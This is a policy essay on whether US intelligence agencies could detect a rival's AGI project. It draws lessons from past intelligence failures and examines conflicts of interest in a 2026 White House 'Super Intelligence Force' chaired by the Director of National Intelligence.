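AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that governments could reliably detect a rival's AGI project. Counting chips and data centres can miss a better algorithm, and a breakthrough might come too fast for spies to report it. Each country would have to watch many laboratories, and the spying could itself cause a crisis, because a rival can't tell an agent who is checking on its progress from one who is stealing its methods. The article also describes a hypothetical case in which the United States sees China stockpile chips for a national cloud service, mistakes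 this for a race to superintelligence, and prepares an attack.

Its main example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. But DeepSeek had released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024 and a detailed paper on the underlying V3 model in December. Since both were public, the surprise is better evidence that officials weren't paying attention than that the project was undetectable. A secret project would be harder to detect.

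A government with a complete copy of a rival laboratory's records would still have to decide how much progress was too much. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, calls the theory's red lines "unclear and unmonitorable" in *Refining MAIM*. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, also questions the assumption that governments will recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives.

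In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival made its lead permanent. They expect countries to threaten sabotage against projects "perceived as imminent threats". They are probably right about how governments behave, but a government can perceive a threat that isn't there, so their argument makes avoiding false alarms even more important.

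The theory's supporters are more convincing that rivals could detect large buildings than the critics are in disputing it, but the critics have the better case on whether rivals could tell a project's purpose and timing. Knowing whether AGI requires a giant site would settle much of the disagreement. Rivals could watch such a site going up long before training began, but if 4,000 chips in an office block were enough, they might learn about the project only from someone inside it.

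### The Soviet atomic bomb

US agencies have tried to track secret foreign technology before. The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project*, a now-declassified top-secret estimate dated 1 July 1949, said the first Soviet atomic bomb would come in mid-1950 at the earliest and most probably in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949.

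Analysts had been using the same two dates for a year. The CIA has written that the forecast last appeared on 24 August, five days before the test. But the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, found a case from after the test. Three days before President Truman announced the test in September, CIA analysts repeated that mid-1953 was the most probable date.

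The analysts had estimated Soviet uranium supplies and had evidence of a finished plant that looked suitable for extracting plutonium, though they thought the Soviets might have built it before there was any plutonium to extract. CIA spies had also learned that purified calcium, which was useful for making uranium metal, was being produced in the Soviet zone of Germany. The analysts failed to consider those reports, according to the National Security Archive.

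Other reports were vague or misleading. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes a witness who described six brick buildings behind an electrified fence at Chirchik, in Soviet Central Asia. Local people said it was an atomic plant, but the witness could describe only the outside. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, an earlier US assessment, noted that in 1947 the Soviet leadership had been "seriously disturbed by the lack of progress". This report of slow progress may have encouraged analysts to pick a late date, but worried leaders can also spend more and speed a project up.

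Soviet secrecy and the analysts' lack of interest in scientific intelligence were part of the problem. Soviet spies had also stolen the American bomb design, which saved them time. The CIA's analysts had warned that such forecasts were "at best educated guesswork", but after a year of repetition the dates may have seemed more certain than they were.

Analysts now use chips as they once used uranium, to estimate how fast a rival can go, though stolen methods or better algorithms could let the rival go faster than estimated. Mundane supplies may again be revealing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so suppliers' records could expose a hidden one. In 1949, American aircraft picked up radioactive dust within days of the Soviet test, but a finished training run leaves no such trace, and a government that built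 AGI could keep it secret for months.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election. In September 1961 a new National Intelligence Estimate put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers, and the United States was ahead.

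The Americans could track Soviet missile tests by radar and intercept the missiles' radio signals, so they knew the weapon worked. They knew much less about how many missiles the Soviets had deployed. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the flights stopped after the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960.

Analysts made up for the missing information by estimating how many missiles Soviet factories could make. But Soviet leaders had chosen to build very few of the clumsy first model and wait for a better one. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made the overestimates worse by boasting about missiles he didn't have.

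An analyst could easily repeat the mistake behind the missile gap by concluding that China has an AGI project because it has enough chips for one. Laboratories boast too, and American companies may benefit from a frightening estimate. But the missile gap was easier to resolve, because new satellite photographs showed hardly any missile sites where analysts had expected them. More photographs of a data centre would reveal much less, because chips used to train AGI look like chips used to recommend videos.

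### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its weapons program. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that employed tens of thousands of people.

US intelligence was suspicious of some Soviet military sites. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from one of them, in Sverdlovsk, and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found this plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

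Western agencies understood the size of the civilian network only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. They had struggled to tell what the network was doing because the equipment that grows bacteria for weapons can also grow them for vaccines, and some of the factories did make civilian products.

The Soviet bioweapons program is the closest of the four cases to AI. A Chinese company could use the same staff and chips for a secret AGI project and a popular chatbot, and the chatbot would be a genuine product. Satellite images would be little help, but one senior researcher could explain the whole project. The agencies waited about 15 years for a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, to reveal the Soviet program, which would be far too long for AI.

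A large AI project would in one way be easier to detect than a germ laboratory, because it needs hard-to-get chips and much more electricity. But the Soviet Union had to hide its biological weapons program because it was breaking a treaty. No treaty bans AGI, so China could do most of the work openly and conceal only the results.

### Iraq in 2002

The agencies can also wrongly conclude that a program exists. In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate said Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of either kind of weapon and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

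United Nations inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, so analysts relied mostly on Iraq's purchases, satellite images and a few human sources. The disputed aluminium tubes turned out to be for rockets. An Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, made up his account of mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the CIA hadn't been able to question him directly before the war.

Iraq had hidden weapons programs before, so analysts treated missing evidence as a sign that it was hiding them again. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that analysts may also have mistaken an increase in satellite photography of suspected chemical weapons sites for an increase in activity there.

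That could happen again with AI. Now that foreign AI has a higher priority, the agencies will probably look at more Chinese data centres and intercept more messages about AGI, even if China changes nothing. Analysts can partly correct for this by recording both how often they look and how often they find something.

The comparison with Iraq has limits, because China does have an AI industry and some of its companies openly say they want to build AGI. But these facts would also make an invented story more convincing, because a source could name a real laboratory, real researchers and a real shipment of chips, and lie only about what the laboratory had built.

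## Whether the assessments are independent and reach the president

The 2002 estimate on Iraq was wrong mainly because analysts read too much into weak evidence. A sound estimate can still fail later if a senior official rewrites it or the president never hears it.

### Why intelligence officers stay out of policy

Analysts tell the government what is happening abroad and what will probably happen next, and policymakers decide what to do about it. Even an honest official who has argued for a policy has a reason to prefer evidence in its favour. For example, someone who persuaded the president to let Nvidia sell chips to China would find it harder than most people to believe a report that the chips had gone to the Chinese army.

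Too much distance from policymakers also does harm. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who later ran the CIA's estimates office, argued in 1949 that analysts must be close enough to know what policymakers need, but not so close as to lose their objectivity. An analyst who never talks to the people deciding on chip exports may write an excellent paper on a question that doesn't matter to them.

American law only partly protects the separation. The 2004 act that created the DNI calls for intelligence "independent of political considerations". It also put the director outside the Executive Office of the President, the group of White House offices that help the president make policy. But the president chooses and can fire the director, and the act doesn't forbid the director from arguing for a policy.

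The best-known warning comes from the 1980s. William Casey, who ran the CIA under President Reagan, also sat in the cabinet and pushed hard for arming rebels in Central America. In 1987 Secretary of State George Shultz told Congress that he had come to doubt some of the intelligence he received. He thought an agency with a policy to defend would be tempted to select information that supported that policy.

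Analysts can also let their politics affect their work. In January 2021 ODNI's ombudsman for analysis, Barry Zulauf, reported on how the agencies had assessed foreign interference in the 2020 election. He found that some China analysts had hesitated to call Chinese actions interference because they disliked the Trump administration's policies and didn't want to support them. Russia analysts complained that senior officials had misrepresented their findings.

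### The dismissals of May 2025

In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport suspected members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. He said the gang was acting at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government. On 7 April the National Intelligence Council finished a memo that contradicted him. The council judged that Maduro's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. FBI analysts partly disagreed, because they thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate.

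The government released the memo on 5 May after a freedom of information request. About a week later Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

ODNI said Gabbard was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of the intelligence agencies, and officials told Fox News that the two were hostile to Trump. A month earlier, *DNI Gabbard Establishes Task Force to Restore Trust in the Intelligence Community* (ODNI, 2025) had announced a group to investigate political bias in the agencies, as part of carrying out the president's orders.

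Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, replied that without evidence of misconduct, analysts could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president. The New York Times then reported emails in which Joe Kent, Gabbard's acting chief of staff, had asked for changes to the memo before it was finished. Kent wanted to make sure it would not be "used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard or the president. His defenders said he was asking for more context about migration under President Biden, a normal request for a senior official.

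Kent's emails are the strongest evidence of pressure, because they give a political reason for the changes. But the council kept its main judgment, so the analysts resisted the pressure that time. It is harder to measure what their successors leave out of later drafts. Zulauf's report shows that the administration's general suspicion of analysts had some basis, but ODNI gave no public example of a judgment that Collins or Langan-Riekhof had distorted.

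The dismissals also deprived the council of experience that would have helped with questions about AGI. Collins had helped run the CIA's work on East Asia, and Langan-Riekhof had led the group that wrote the 2021 edition of *Global Trends*.

### How close is Iran to a bomb?

A dispute over Iran more closely resembled what a judgment about AGI would involve, because it concerned how near a rival was to a dangerous technology. In March 2025 Gabbard told Congress that the agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Reporters reminded Trump of this in June, as Israel was bombing Iranian nuclear sites. "I don't care what she said," he answered, adding that he thought Iran was very close to having a nuclear weapon.

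Gabbard then wrote that Iran could make a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to finish one, and said the press had taken her testimony out of context. Her two statements are compatible, because a country can be able to build a weapon quickly without actually building one. But the difference between ability and decision was the agencies' most useful finding, and it got lost as soon as the question became political. The same could easily happen with a judgment about AGI.

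After American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites, someone leaked an early DIA assessment that the attack had delayed the country's nuclear program by only a few months. Trump insisted the bombing had destroyed the sites. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, in August 2025. Officials cited a loss of confidence without giving details, so the assessment may not have been the reason. Analysts at other agencies would still have noticed that the firing followed an assessment Trump had contradicted.

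### How often Trump takes the daily brief

From his inauguration to the end of May 2025, Trump sat for the President's Daily Brief 14 times, according to an NBC News count of the sessions on his public schedule. That is less than once a week. He had 55 sessions in the same months of 2017, and Joe Biden had 90 in the same months of 2021. The White House said that Trump was constantly in touch with his national security team and got intelligence in real time.

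The count understates what he learns, because advisers can pass on the brief's contents in conversation and a schedule may omit some sessions. It also does not cover 2026. In May 2025 Gabbard moved the staff who prepare the brief from the CIA to her office, which gave the director more control over what goes into it.

Infrequent briefings matter more for gradual changes than for sudden events. Somebody would phone the president if the NSA learned that a Chinese model had broken into American power companies, but not if the best Chinese models had gone from five months behind in spring to four months behind in autumn. A president notices that kind of change only if he is briefed regularly by people who remember what they told him before. Most of what the agencies can say about China's AI concerns gradual changes like this.

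Company executives can fill the gap. Jensen Huang, for example, was a top adviser to Trump on AI policy while running Nvidia, as Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* notes.

### Jay Clayton's three jobs

Jay Clayton became DNI on 3 August 2026. He is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020 and later served as the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He studied engineering and economics before law, according to the Indian newspaper Sakshi. He has experience with cyber and espionage cases but has never worked as an intelligence analyst or an AI researcher.

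He took a public position on AI within weeks. In a CNBC interview in September, he called it a "national security issue" and argued against pausing its development, because other countries would continue. "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy," he said, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. At the time, his only job was to oversee intelligence.

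On 4 October Trump put him at the head of a new Super Intelligence Force, which reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its stated purpose is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests. Bao Yilong's *“AI沙皇”人选定了！*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that draws on The Wall Street Journal, lists most of the members:

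| Person | Main job in October 2026 | Part in the Force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chair |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary of defence for research and engineering | Vice-chair, dealing with AI companies |
| Scott Kupor | Head of the federal personnel office | Vice-chair, dealing with critical infrastructure and other industries |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Vice-chair, dealing with consumers, children, privacy and free speech |
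| JD Vance | Vice president | Member |
| Pete Hegseth | Defence secretary | Member |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Member |
| Susie Wiles | White House chief of staff | Member |
| Richard Walters | Deputy chief of staff | Member |
| David Sacks | Investor, and Trump's previous AI czar | Outside adviser |
| Condoleezza Rice | Former secretary of state | Outside adviser |

Clayton is the only one of the eleven whose main job is intelligence, although Hegseth's department includes the NSA and the DIA. The members' views differ. Sacks has backed the idea of AI companies slowing down, provided they do it themselves without waiting for permission.

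The Force must report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. It will also study existing and possible new laws, and review how the authorities learn about hacks, data breaches and jailbreaks, in which users get a model to ignore its safety rules (Yeni Şafak, *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*). Officials expect to let the companies handle most of the risks. According to the Greek site To Thema, the Force was also told to avoid too much regulation and "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to keep out competitors.

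The Force's reported tasks don't include estimating how close China is to AGI. But it can hardly advise on how tightly to control American companies without relying on such an estimate, because the main argument against strict rules is that China would catch up. Clayton made that argument himself when he discussed the new job with the Journal. According to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*, he warned of the dangers of falling behind and said the president wanted to ensure that "we stay the leaders in superintelligence".

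The 120 days, counted from 4 October, end on 1 February 2027, which is also the legal deadline for the next Annual Threat Assessment. So Clayton must give the president advice on AI policy and give Congress a neutral account of foreign AI by the same day.

### What the Force has done since October

The Force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The Force was concentrating on what it could do under current law, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026), which also reported that Clayton was getting "mostly positive marks" in Washington by 19 October. Those marks were for managing a policy group,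 so they are little evidence about his handling of intelligence.

On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. It will be the department's main contact with Clayton's Force, as The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains. In Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), Attorney General Todd Blanche describes the two as partners.

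Stephen Miller then replaced Wiles as White House chief of staff, and one of his first acts was to remove the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. According to *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026), the removal came during a run of technical failures that included disruption to the NSA's classified communications network. Officials said they had no sign of a coordinated attack.

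On 23 November Clayton also became acting national cyber director, until the Senate votes on Trump's nominee, Kirsten Davies (MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*). The cyber director is the president's main adviser on cyber policy and works inside the Executive Office of the President. Congress decided in 2004 not to put the DNI in that office. Cairncross had been carrying out the June order on testing frontier models before release. Clayton therefore temporarily runs an office that makes policy on those tests and also oversees the agencies that use the results to judge foreign models.

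In early December, AI companies and the government discussed how to carry out September's voluntary safety agreement. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that they want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January. The committee's first findings will probably come too late for the Force's report if the Force delivers it on time.

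### A direct line to the president

Clayton's position could solve the problem of briefs going unread. He chairs a group that answers directly to the president and includes the vice president and the defence and treasury secretaries. If NSA analysts found that a Chinese model was much better at hacking than its published scores indicated, he could present the result in one meeting to the people who control military networks and export policy. A paper from the National Intelligence Council might take weeks to reach all of them.

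At least once, an intelligence chief with access to the president has judged a threat better than his analysts. In August 1962 CIA director John McCone told President Kennedy that he suspected the Soviet Union of planning to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The agency's analysts judged this unlikely the following month, but McCone was right. Kennedy didn't act on the warning until a spy plane photographed the missiles in October. McCone's access let him share his suspicion with the president, but it didn't make up for his lack of evidence.

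The new job may also help with net assessment, because the Force deals with the American companies and its members may hear about a model months before the public does. If Clayton could lawfully share some of this information with analysts, they would be less likely to conclude wrongly that a Chinese advance had put China ahead.

However, the companies may not tell him much. A laboratory may hesitate to report an escaped model to the Force because the Force's vice-chair heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for misleading consumers, and its partner at the Justice Department can prosecute them. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, points out that the intelligence chief now leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Americans who worry about surveillance may object to that even if he never misuses what he learns.

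### Judging a race he is supposed to win

As chair of the Force, Clayton is supposed to keep America ahead in AI, and as DNI he is responsible for telling the president and Congress whether it is ahead. The Securities and Exchange Commission, where he used to work, has a rule for a similar situation. It doesn't let an accountant help manage a company and then audit its books, because the accountant would be checking the results of decisions he had helped to make.

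The conflict can affect what the president hears even if the director is honest. A director has to decide which findings to bring to the president and which drafts need more work. A director who thinks a pause would be a mistake might sincerely find a report of rapid Chinese progress more urgent than a report that Beijing would also be willing to slow down. He might send the second report back for better sources, and nobody could prove that this was wrong.

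Critics might expect him to exaggerate China's progress, since a close race is the best argument against slowing down, but he also has a reason to play it down. Trump told AI executives in September, "We have a very big lead, and we're going to keep our lead." An assessment that China was only four months behind would be awkward for Trump and for the director whose task is to preserve that lead. The two incentives won't reliably cancel out, and together they make bias harder to correct because a reader doesn't know in which direction to adjust.

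The analysts also have to consider their own jobs. They know what happened to Collins and Langan-Riekhof after the memo on Tren de Aragua. The Force reports to the chief of staff, now Miller, who was a leading advocate of using the Alien Enemies Act. No public evidence shows that he or Clayton has interfered with an assessment of AI, but analysts can become cautious even without interference.

Both readings of Clayton's position can be true. He may get more intelligence about AI to the president than any previous director, but the president may have less reason to trust it. The conflict between Clayton's roles would be easy to reduce without losing his access to the president. The chair of the National Intelligence Council could present the judgment on China's progress to the Force, including any dissents, while Clayton took part only in the policy debate. Clayton could also hand the Force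 to someone else after its report, since officials have said the work may pass to other agencies.

The February documents offer an early test of whether the separation is working. It probably is if the threat assessment gives a rough estimate of how far behind China is and how sure the agencies are, and the Force's report uses the same estimate. If the assessment is vague about China's progress but the Force's report makes confident claims about it, that confidence will have come from something other than the published analysis.

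### One name for spam filters and superhuman machines

A judgment can also lose its meaning through its wording. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order Trump signed on 29 September, replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in government writing. It covers official letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and makes no exception for intelligence analysis. Agencies don't have to change laws or older documents. Under the full text, published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any applicable setting.

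Trump's order that agencies replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" applies the new name to all AI systems, not only powerful ones. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. Trump explained the change by saying, "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial. It's very powerful," according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

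| What the analyst is describing | What researchers call it | What the order calls it |
|---|---|---|
| A program that sorts spam from real email | AI | Super Intelligence |
| A Chinese chatbot that people can download today | AI, or a frontier model if it is among the best | Super Intelligence |
| A system as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks | AGI | Super Intelligence |
| A system far better than people at everything | Superintelligence | Super Intelligence |

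An analyst might write that China "will probably use Super Intelligence in its air defences by 2028". This is a modest forecast, which may already have come true, if "Super Intelligence" means software that tells drones from birds, but an extremely alarming one if it means a superhuman machine. "Probably" expresses the same likelihood in both cases, so the agencies' careful scale of likelihood doesn't help a reader who has misunderstood the term.

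The change will also make it harder to compare assessments from different years. In 2026 ODNI wrote that China aims to be "the global AI leader by 2030". If the 2027 edition uses "SI leader" instead, a senator could easily mistake the new American term for a sign that Beijing had become more ambitious.

Translation may be the worst problem. The ordinary Chinese term for AI, *rengong zhineng*, means "artificial intelligence". An agency that rendered it as "Super Intelligence" would make a provincial plan for smarter factories read like a plan for superhuman machines. The literal translation would be accurate, but the order doesn't say whether analysts may use it.

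Analysts can avoid most of these misunderstandings by describing what a system does. "A Chinese SI model that can break into a company's network without human help" is clear whatever "SI" stands for. The order replaces only the shorter term, so it doesn't forbid the phrase "artificial general intelligence."

The meaning of "Super Intelligence" may soon change again. The order gave the president's science adviser until 28 November to propose a new legal definition that reflects the abilities of today's best systems. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, the term would cover spam filters in documents from late 2026 but not in later ones. Readers would have to check a document's date to know what the agencies meant.
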